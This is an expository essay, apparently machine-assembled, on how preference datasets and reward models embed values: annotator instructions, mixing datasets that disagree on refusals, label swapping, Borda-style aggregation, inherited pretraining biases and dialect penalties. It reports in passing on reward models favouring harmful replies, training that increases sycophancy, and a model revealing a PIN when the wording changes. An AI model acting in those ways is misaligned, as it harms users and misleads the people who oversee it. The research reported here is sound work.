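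The instructions given to annotators also complicate inferences from HH-RLHF about what people value. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the type of prompt and the annotator's objective are perfectly correlated in this dataset, which has one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. So when annotators marked down an answer for engaging with an illegal request, we can't tell from the dataset whether they were expressing their own beliefs or only following Anthropic's instructions.

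Some choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people will readily answer questions they have no opinion on. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. An expressed preference in the statistical sense therefore means only that choices went one way more often than the other, which could happen because a minority cared and everyone else clicked at random.

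### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often combine preference datasets to get more data. To test whether this makes sense, Movva and colleagues chose features general enough to occur in most datasets and had a language model mark which answer in a pair showed more of each feature, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. Direct, specific answers won in nearly every dataset. On many other features, the preferences in Reddit and LMArena were the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Critical answers that stressed bad consequences did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment.

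A rough calculation shows what mixing does to refusals. By the conversion above, a refusal wins about 34.5% of its comparisons in LMArena, and about 57% in HH-RLHF when the request is violent or illegal. Suppose that a share w of such comparisons in a mixture comes from LMArena and the rest from HH-RLHF, and that the reward model can't tell them apart. Refusals then win a share of

0.345w + 0.57(1 − w)

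which falls below one half when w is more than about 31%. With 25% from LMArena, the reward model learns to favour refusing slightly, and with 50% it learns to penalise it. Whoever decides how much of each dataset to include has decided when the chatbot should refuse, perhaps without knowing it. (The calculation is only a sketch. The two refusal features aren't exactly the same, and a real reward model might notice that the prompts differ and learn a separate rule for each kind.)

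The proportions of different sources in a preference mixture often seem to depend on how much data was available. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) breaks down one such mixture, the RLHFlow dataset, which has nearly 800,000 pairs. About 43% come from UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4. The helpfulness part of HH-RLHF makes up 14%, Reddit 12%, and PKU-SafeRLHF, the source with expert judgements about safety, 3%. These shares work like the points in a rubric, but they can be set without anyone deciding how much each source should count.

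There is some evidence that training on conflicting preferences makes models worse. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) trained models on data with increasing amounts of conflict between different aspects of quality, and their performance fell severely when they were trained on all of it. Selecting the less conflicting pairs prevented most of the harm. But that experiment didn't use the datasets in the table above. Movva and colleagues say only that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways, and they didn't test this by training a model on a mixture.

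Annotators within one dataset also contradict each other. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched HH-RLHF for choices that clash with those in similar conversations and had a language model decide which choice was at fault. It found 3,873 flawed records, about 2.4% of the dataset, including some in which annotators preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Some of these choices are surely mistakes, but others may come from annotators who thought the refusal was silly. Calling those choices flawed means siding with the annotators who chose differently.

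### Repairing a dataset, or overruling the people in it

Movva and colleagues also used their method to change what LMArena's data reward. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels, so that the refusal counted as the chosen answer. They then trained a small reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its results on mathematics, instruction following and other abilities didn't change significantly.

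Guessing would score 25%, so the original reward model had learned to rate unsafe answers higher quite consistently. It is impressive that a thousand labels undid much of that, but the edited model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong.

However, the gain is an increase in agreement with RewardBench 2's labels for which answers are safe. The edit and the test both favour refusing, so the result is good evidence that the edit worked as intended, but it can't be used to judge how often a chatbot should refuse.

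Movva and colleagues write that the refusals in these pairs were correct. Some of the examples they print support this, and others are debatable. In one, a user wants a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who turns out to have eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it, and the other declined because the piece implied harmful acts. Many adults would say the first model was right to write it, and similar jokes appear on television. Other examples are sexual, and most people would side with the refusal in a few of them. The relabelling treats all the examples alike because the autoencoder grouped them under one feature.

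*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) found that the strictness of an AI system's guardrails is "outright controversial" among users, which makes it hard to present either side's labels as errors. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error if the reason for it is invalid. "I wanted the story and this answer contains it" is a valid reason for a vote, even when there are better reasons against writing the story.

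Swapping a label also changes the data more than deleting it would. Deletion would leave the reward model with less evidence on refusals, whereas a swap records that somebody preferred the refusal when they preferred the story. If LMArena's votes are meant to show what the public likes, those thousand swapped records are false.

The best defence of the edit is that a developer doesn't have to follow such votes. Visitors to a ranking site have no special authority over what a company's chatbot should do, and those who vote for instructions on how to hurt someone aren't the ones who get hurt. This argument is convincing for requests that endanger other people, but much less so for crude fiction, which mainly affects the adult who asked for it.

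The choice has consequences beyond training, because LMArena also uses its votes to rank commercial models. Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the swapped labels, using Elo scores, the chess rating system. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the usual Elo formula, a 112-point gain would raise a model's win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%.

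The technique can train in harmful values as well as good ones. Arora and colleagues also swap labels so that an answer expressing a chosen value always wins, and they did this for 15 values, including honesty, empathy, deception and violence. They discourage anyone from training in the harmful ones outside research. They found that training in one value tends to strengthen others too. Every value they trained in, good or bad, made models use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic. A developer who edits a dataset for one purpose should therefore check for effects on other behaviour, including behaviour the original audit didn't cover.

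There are ways to make the same correction without rewriting anyone's vote. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use sparse autoencoders to find what separates chosen from rejected answers in Dolci, a widely used open dataset, before training on it. They found, among other things, that training on Dolci makes a model easier to trick into breaking its safety rules. They then compare several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted feature. One is to filter the data, and another is to adjust the reward:

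new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the feature)

This adjustment substantially reduced traits such as overconfidence that had been planted in 5% of the training data. Filtering out individual words worked less well for traits that run through a whole answer.

Applying a negative λ to the refusal feature in LMArena's data would make refusing more attractive without changing any votes. The developer would still be overruling the voters, but it could publish λ, a single number, and readers could object if they thought it too high or too low. If the developer swapped a thousand labels instead, readers couldn't tell them from the other votes.

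## Whose judgement does a reward model end up representing?

A developer can deliberately overrule annotators by swapping their labels. Even without such edits, a reward model's scores can differ from its annotators' views, and even more from the public's. The scores depend on whom the developer hired, how training combines those people's choices, and which language model the developer started from.

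### Who did the labelling

Early preference datasets came from very few people. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) reports that HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the comparisons, and that PKU-SafeRLHF had only 28 annotators in total. HH-RLHF doesn't record which annotator made which choice, so outsiders can't check whether a handful of people account for its preferences.

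Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to widen the pool of raters by recruiting 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that offers people paid research tasks. In the UK and the US they matched samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies so that Europeans and North Americans wouldn't take most of the places, but the overall sample still leans white, Western and educated. Participants chose their own topics, received answers from up to four models to each opening message, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what a good answer is.

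Model rankings differed by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

A simulation gives better evidence that the make-up of the panel matters. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, used their average ratings to choose one model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. The models chosen by all-white panels suited the US sample as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would choose the all-white panel and not notice that it served non-white participants worse. No panel could have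 pleased everyone, though, because even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

Zhang and colleagues at Meta built the preference dataset Community Alignment. A vendor hired 3,603 annotators for it in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The instructions told them to rely only on their own opinions, not on what the company might value.

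Zhang and colleagues report that they struggled to recruit a representative group. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. After a second round of recruitment, the dataset includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education. More than 80% of the Indian annotators had completed post-secondary education. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked written explanations in English. This requirement excluded people such as Brazilians who speak only Portuguese, who might depend more than most on a chatbot that works well in Portuguese.

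Before building the dataset, they also commissioned a YouGov survey of 15,000 people, nationally representative in each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a plea for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers. Three of the answers differed along a value dimension. Most of these dimensions came from the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel, who contrast traditional with secular values, and security with self-expression. People's choices varied widely within each country but hardly differed between countries. A panel with the right number of Brazilians could therefore still miss much of what Brazilians disagree about. The regional differences in PRISM don't contradict this, since many of its conversations were about controversial subjects.

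Recruiting varied people achieves little if the answers they see are all alike. When Zhang and colleagues put the same requests to 21 language models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of the people surveyed. This figure probably understates how many people the models suit, because the main analysis leaves out the times people chose the survey's fourth answer, a Llama model's ordinary reply. Americans chose that reply 61% of the time and Indians 35%.

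The follow-up experiment is more convincing. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and answers and had an LLM judge relabel them, always choosing the more traditional answer. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels. Its answers were more traditional than the original model's only 53% of the time. When the candidate answers came from a prompt asking for four responses with diverse values, the figure was 82%. The labels followed the same rule in both cases, so the difference came from the candidate answers.

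### How training pools a divided group

Training has to combine everyone's choices into one score per answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. In the earlier example, the question about the father who keeps falling might get three replies: A says to respect his wish to stay at home, B suggests a trial stay in a care home, and C says to arrange the move now. In this example, 60% of the annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

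A majority prefers A to both B and C, but A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against C, which averages to 70%. If every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
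| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. Training raises an answer's score when the model predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score when it predicts too many. The scores stop changing when each answer's total predicted wins match its total actual wins, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the highest average win rate ends up with the highest score.

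Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that reward models rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, and the model has to generalise from similar answers elsewhere in the data, so the result is only a guide to the ranking that training tends towards.

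B isn't obviously the wrong winner, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, while majority rule favours the answer that most annotators prefer to each rival. People have long argued about such voting rules, and a developer who adopts the standard training formula in effect chooses the Borda count, perhaps without realising there was a choice.

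The result also depends on C, although nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so whoever generates the candidate answers can change which one wins. Annotators can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more worried about cases where a minority has much more at stake. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from well-off families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Say that 80% of students lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain twenty. The average effect is

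0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

but the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of its comparisons. A vote records which answer somebody prefers, not how much it matters to them.

Training ranks answers by their average benefit if the variation between people follows the same pattern for every answer. That is plausible when the variation comes from small lapses of attention, but not in the Pell Grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Ratings such as those from PRISM's slider give some information about how strongly people feel, though one person may give an 80 where another who feels the same gives a 60. The danger of weighting votes by intensity is that it gives more power to people with extreme views.

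### Whether disagreement is noise

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for disagreement but treats it as randomness. If 60% of annotators choose A over B and there are no other answers, the fitted difference in scores is about 0.41, whether the annotators form two firm camps or each one wavers and picks A 60% of the time.

Asking the same people again would show whether a 60/40 split comes from people who waver or from two firm camps. People who choose one answer 60% of the time would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while members of firm camps would nearly always repeat theirs. But HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment has at least ten for 2,582 of its prompts, and its median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers can at least check whether the same people keep taking the same side.

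Some disagreement is clearly noise. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who failed repeated checks, such as questions where only one of the answers was relevant to the request. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent annotators reversed many verdicts, which also suggests noise. Physicians' overall strictness explained little of their disagreement about HealthBench.

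On questions about religion or family, though, treating disagreement as noise is hard to defend. Kirk and colleagues found groups of participants who had asked nearly the same thing, including seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these groups. A method that averages these people's choices represents the more common view, or a compromise, and treats it as everyone's view with some error.

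Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement in the reward model. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version gives answer A an average μ(A) and a spread σ(A), and fits both to the choices with

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a wide spread.

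They tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. In models trained on only one part, the answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they combined the parts without telling the model which was which, the share fell to 53%. The method detected that the annotators were applying different standards. But it can't identify the cause of a wide spread in scores by itself, because careless annotators would also widen it.

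A developer can then decide how to treat contested answers. On prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on both parts preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time when each answer was judged by its average predicted score. When Siththaranjan and colleagues instead used the bottom 1% of each answer's predicted scores, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was only two points below the ordinary model's.

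Using the bottom 1% gives the people who most dislike an answer something close to a veto. This seems right for instructions that could get someone killed, but on abortion or religion it could penalise every answer that says anything definite.

There are other ways to keep the disagreement, and they don't agree on the father's case either:

| Method | Which reply wins |
|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry score per reply | B, the trial stay |
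| A majority vote on each pair | A, staying at home |
| A separate reward model for each camp | A for 60% of users, B for 40% |
| A range of scores, judged by its low end | B, since 40% rank A last |

Separate reward models look attractive because the family asking for advice could get an answer that fits its own values. They require data that record who chose what, as PRISM and Community Alignment do. They also can't settle cases where one person's preference affects others. If some users want help harassing an ex-partner, giving them their own reward model doesn't solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether there are limits to what counts as legitimate feedback.

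### What the underlying model brings with it

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and training it further to predict annotators' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* how much of the original model remains after this training.

A reward model can score any text, including a single word, so they gave it a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The results therefore don't depend on which answers happen to be sampled. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

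To go beyond single words, the researchers used lists that psychologists had compiled and checked. One list contains words about agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, relationships with others ("friends", "family"). The researchers tested ten leading reward models with 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as one would expect if the rankings reflect approval. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models. So it would be wrong to say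 that Llama-based reward models generally put freedom above love.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. To compare two of them, they took the probability that each assigns to a word, p for Gemma and q for Llama, and calculated

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor excludes words that neither model would use, for which even a thousandfold difference in probability, such as one in a million against one in a billion, has no practical effect. The second shows which model favours a word. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" was the word Llama most favoured, while "Love" was Gemma's second, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

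Published reward models may differ because their developers trained them differently, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed constant. With a second dataset, the gap shrank as they increased the data from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely offset the difference between the starting models.

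PRISM, whose annotators were carefully recruited, falls short of that threshold. Its 27,172 sets of rated answers yield at most about 67,000 pairs, even counting every pairing of the four opening answers. On these results, a reward model trained only on PRISM would still partly reflect whether it started from Llama or Gemma.

Training on 100,000 preferences may not be enough to close the gap in other cases. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, and their gap with the others didn't close after 100,000 preferences. Two reward models from another team kept a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities. However, Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and adjusting all the weights might remove more of the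 difference.

It is also uncertain how well a reward model's scores for one-word answers predict its scores for advice. Earlier tests with answers of up to nine tokens gave similar patterns, but a full reply about a father and a care home would be much longer. Someone could test this directly by having matched Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models score replies that differ only in whether they put the father's independence or his family first. If the word lists are a good guide, the Llama-based models should favour independence more than the Gemma-based ones do.

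### Dialect as a test case

Dialect is a useful test because researchers can change a text's wording while keeping its meaning. African American Language (AAL), also called African American English, has its own regular grammar, in which speakers can leave out "is", as in "she at work".

Developers' written instructions can rank dialects before any rater states a preference. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) includes a guide for writers who were rewriting answers in an encyclopedic style. The guide requires "perfect grammar, spelling, and punctuation" and rules out colloquialisms. It doesn't specify a dialect, presumably because most writers would assume the mainstream one.

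In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a set of prompts each paired with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into African American Language (AAL) using rules that AAL speakers had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often than on the originals, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the same question left out "is".

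They also had the models score two versions of the same answer to a question in AAL, one in AAL and one in mainstream English. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

The results are much weaker for text that people wrote themselves. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs, each made up of a text in African American Language (AAL), usually a tweet, and a mainstream version of it. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL texts higher, and two showed no clear difference. Tweets without a prompt are unlike anything a reward model normally scores, so this doesn't refute the main finding. But the machine translations are flawed too. AAL speakers who checked one of the two sets of translation rules rated the results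 only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the penalty may be for odd text rather than for AAL. A useful control would be to make mainstream answers equally odd and measure how far their scores fall.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) reports less consistent results. Elle, who also worked on the study of Llama and Gemma, gave ten reward models reasoning problems in mainstream English and in AAL, each followed by the same correct answer. The models gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in mainstream English, and when logic and planning problems were in AAL. On mathematics there was no significant difference. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and further training reversed the direction for one provider's Llama-based model.

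The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer and Elle changed the dialect of the question. A reward model could dislike answers in AAL and have no stable reaction to questions in it. The Bradley–Terry formula also suggests that Elle's differences may have little effect on a chatbot. Training compares answers to the same question, so if a reward model adds some amount k to every answer to an AAL question, then

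(r(A) + k) − (r(B) + k) = r(A) − r(B)

and its predictions don't change. Nothing in the preference data pushes k towards zero, and it could easily be positive for one kind of problem and negative for another. RLHF also isn't affected, since it teaches a model which answers to a given question score best. A lower score for answers in AAL doesn't cancel in this way, so Mire and colleagues' test is more relevant to how a chatbot will write.

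The papers disagree about whether reward models penalise the words of the dialect. With the one-word method, Elle found that tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate". These words differ in meaning as well as dialect, and none of them is a sensible answer to what the greatest thing ever is. Still, together with the mixed results for tweets, this finding makes a blanket penalty on AAL unlikely. It also shows that scores for single words may not predict scores for whole answers, which is a reason for caution about the results for "Freedom" and "Love".

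Neither paper establishes whether the penalty on AAL answers comes from annotators or from the underlying model. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the preference datasets, so annotators rarely had a chance to choose it. Elle found that language models predict AAL less well than mainstream English even before preference training. Across nine models, the average gap was 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, so the probability they gave each next token was typically only about 57% as high in AAL as in mainstream English. Researchers could separate the two causes by training two copies of the same base model on the same pairs of answers, some of them in natural AAL. AAL speakers would label the pairs for one copy, and other people would label them for the other. If the penalty were equally large in both, the annotators would probably not be its source.

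## How do developers come to overlook the values they build in?

A style guide that requires perfect grammar ranks some dialects above others, though its writer may never have thought about dialect. Researchers have interviewed people who make AI systems and datasets, and have read their papers, to learn how they overlook such choices.

### Sixteen makers of human-like AI

In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) looked for neuronormativity, which means treating the social behaviour typical of non-autistic people as the standard for everyone. By that standard, an autistic person who avoids eye contact or speaks in a flat voice lacks social skills. A rival view, the double empathy problem, is that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. To support this view, Rizvi and colleagues cite research in which autistic people had high rapport with one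 another.

The study's participants were 16 people in the United States who design, build or study human-like AI, such as chatbots, robots and digital avatars. Each gave two interviews of 30 to 45 minutes and filled in two surveys. The first half covered a recent project, including how participants chose the system's behaviour and what annoyed its users. The second half covered diversity and disability, partly through imagined scenes at work, such as a colleague who wears headphones while giving a talk.

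Twelve of the 16 participants had not considered what neurodivergent users, such as autistic people and people with ADHD or dyslexia, might need. Yet participants had often thought about other users. Twelve discussed access for people with physical disabilities or in other countries, and one had added a screen reader for blind users. Seven participants showed some awareness of neurodivergent people's traits. At least three of these seven were among those who hadn't considered neurodivergent users in their own work, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

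Twelve participants also did not discuss how their work might shape people's ideas of normal communication, although the interviewers asked what users and other researchers might conclude from it. In another passage, Rizvi and colleagues write that 12 believed their work would have no such effect. That is a stronger claim, because someone who has never thought about a question may have no belief about the answer.

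The study is better evidence of how oversights happen than of how common they are. Even in a random sample, 12 out of 16 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 48% and 93%. This sample wasn't random, because Rizvi and colleagues approached 154 professionals, advertised on social media and asked participants to suggest others. The participants made chatbots and robots, not benchmarks, so the findings may not apply to people who write rubrics.

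### When "robotic" is a complaint

Participants most often complained that their own systems seemed "uncanny". One called text-only communication "overly robotic", another worried that monotone advice would make a bot seem less human, and a third said that a robot meant to be a caregiver came across as a child. Rizvi and colleagues point out that people also call autistic adults robotic and childlike, and that many autistic people prefer text because it is clearer and puts them under less social pressure. The first participant was therefore treating a form of communication that many autistic people prefer as a failure to seem human.

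The participants were describing machines, though, and the researchers drew the comparison with autistic people. Some of the complaints may also simply be about defects. An avatar whose face moves slightly wrongly could bother anyone. Some of the traits participants wanted also do not fit that comparison. Six wanted their system to be simple, and six wanted it to be serious, which included not being too positive. Guidance on accessible chatbots also recommends plain, literal language.

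Friendliness is a clearer case because some participants had a particular style in mind. One wanted a system that was "cute, perky, and friendly". Suppose a rubric gives 5 points to replies that "sound warm and natural", and a user asks how to return a broken kettle. One reply opens with sympathy and an emoji before giving the steps, and the other just lists the steps. A grader who shares that participant's idea of friendliness would give the points only to the first. The rubric's author might sincerely deny taking any position on autism.

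### Habits and copies

The simplest explanation is that people treat their own habits as human nature. One participant replaced a numerical scale with words because numbers felt "unnatural". When participants did think about neurodivergent users, they often guessed what those users needed. Without having studied those needs, one said that neurodivergent users need a robot to motivate them, and another left out humour in case these users misread it.

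People who make datasets also describe how hard it is to notice the values they build in. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had each built at least one dataset intended to be fair. "There's this stuff we swim in that we don't really realize is even there," one of them said. The sample is useful because everyone in it cared about fairness, but most of them came from North America and Europe.

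Personal experience seems to help developers notice what they might otherwise overlook. In Rizvi and colleagues' study, one participant began to see a need for accessibility features after thinking of a sibling with impaired vision. But the same participant, one of only two neurodivergent people in the study, had no answer when asked about neurodivergent users. Another participant was blind and had worked on a system with a prominent human-like face. Neither participant seems to have been projecting their own needs onto everyone else. Hiring people from the affected group may make an oversight less likely, but these two cases suggest it won't reliably prevent one.

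Copying better explains why a bot has a face. One team imitated ChatGPT's interface to keep things simple, and another participant was inspired by the bird in the language app Duolingo, whose expression changes with how much the user practises. Someone who copies a design doesn't have to decide whether a bot should have a face or show disappointment, because an earlier team already decided. Participants readily said that other products had influenced them, but didn't mention that their own might influence someone else.

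Dataset makers copy categories in much the same way. Two of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed knew that medical data usually record gender as male or female, and that this leaves some people out. Participants still felt that, for practical reasons, they had to use categories they thought inadequate. The first person to use such a category may have overlooked the problem, while a later one sees it and uses the category anyway. Someone who downloads the finished dataset can't tell which happened.

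### Whose job it is

Some participants saw the problem as another team's responsibility. "We weren't UI [user interface] people; we were ML [machine learning] people," one told Rizvi and colleagues. Another assigned accessibility to the product team. A third expected it to be added once someone commercialised the system, and doubted that a tool for doctors and biologists needed it, overlooking the fact that doctors can be disabled.

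Rizvi and colleagues report that three participants who focused on human-computer interaction raised the issue of biased models, while three who focused on AI did not. They take this as a sign that technical training neglects ethics. The contrast is shaky, since their table lists one of the first three as working in AI. The participant who spoke of "ML people" had also made a bot friendly to colour-blind users. Perhaps developers routinely check for colour blindness but not for neurodivergence, in which case their job title matters less than which checks have become standard.

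Building a dataset involves even more handovers. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees relied on translators to decide how to express the concepts in Spanish. Outside vendors often hire the annotators and may refuse to identify them, so the dataset's makers can't check whether, for example, all the annotators come from one city. Another interviewee had trouble collecting comments directly from annotators through a vendor's platform.

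An annotator may be the first to notice that a label doesn't fit, but Branford and Kraft argue that annotators have little room to act on such doubts. Annotators depend on the work for income, and clients set strict criteria and supervise them closely, so the labels tend to reflect the client's view. The client may then read the labels as independent confirmation of that view.

### What employers and reviewers reward

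Six of the 16 participants named their organisation's priorities as a barrier to accessibility, making this the most common barrier. One participant's employer neglected accessibility because it didn't sell to consumers, although its own employees used the system. This participant had more freedom on university projects. Another participant, whose organisation had established accessibility standards, felt better supported but also worried about monotone advice. Standards written for screen readers and colour contrast don't necessarily address tone.

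Money and time came up throughout Zhao and colleagues' interviews. One interviewee struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays and other scans, even at $75 or $100 an hour. Another described clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of customers when the other 99% would be fine. Those clients knew about the 1% and decided not to pay, which is closer to imposing a value than to overlooking one.

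Zhao and colleagues' interviewees said that academic reviewers may ask how often annotators agreed and take low agreement as a sign of poor data. That is reasonable when the task is labelling cats. But when the task is judging whether a joke is offensive, it gives researchers a reason to remove disagreement before they publish the dataset, either by majority vote or by dropping the disputed items. The published dataset then shows high agreement, and readers may conclude that the question was never contentious.

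Published papers show more broadly what the field rewards. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and noted each property a paper presented as desirable.

| What the papers contained | Share of the 100 papers |
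|---|---|
| Praise for performance | 96% |
| Praise for generalisation, meaning that a method works beyond its original data | 89% |
| Praise for efficiency | 84% |
| Praise for novelty | 77% |
| No mention of a need in society | 68% |
| A rigorous link to a need in society | 4% |
| No mention of possible harm | 98% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a given paper contained (0.45, corrected for chance). They agreed more about whether it mentioned social needs and possible harms (0.60 and 0.79), so the findings on needs and harms are more dependable.

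Birhane and colleagues use "value" for any property that people consider desirable in a thing, such as speed in an antelope, so praising accuracy isn't in itself a moral judgement. Authors may also have thought about harm without mentioning it, because conference papers are short and they write them to please reviewers. The figures are informative for the same reason, since they show that a researcher could write one of the most-cited papers of the year without telling reviewers whom the work might hurt.

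The newest of these papers is from 2019, and AI conferences have since encouraged authors to add ethics statements. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used word lists to find them in the rest. Computer vision researchers still stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. Across the AI fields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade, which Jiang and colleagues read as researchers stating their values more clearly.

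Birhane and colleagues had warned against this kind of automation because keyword searches in their tests favoured values that are easy to spot and missed subtle ones. The word lists did reasonably well on Jiang and colleagues' own test sentences, scoring between 0.71 and 0.88 out of 1 depending on the value. But Jiang and colleagues treat stock phrases such as "propose a technique" as implying novelty, and it's debatable whether someone who writes that is expressing a value or just following the conventions of an abstract. They also didn't look at the rest of each paper, where authors usually discuss limitations.

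In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) examined how researchers in medical imaging justify using foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to their own tasks. They found detailed justifications both for using such models and for avoiding them. Perhaps researchers explain their values only when colleagues might have chosen differently, in which case the values they leave out may be the ones the field shares most widely.

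### Labels in a hurry

Computer vision has relied on large hand-labelled datasets for longer than chatbot development has. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) examined 114 publications about vision datasets, sampled from a corpus of about 500 datasets, and concluded that the datasets' makers valued efficiency over care. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a history of ImageNet, describes a culture that valued collecting ever more data and hid some of the labour behind it.

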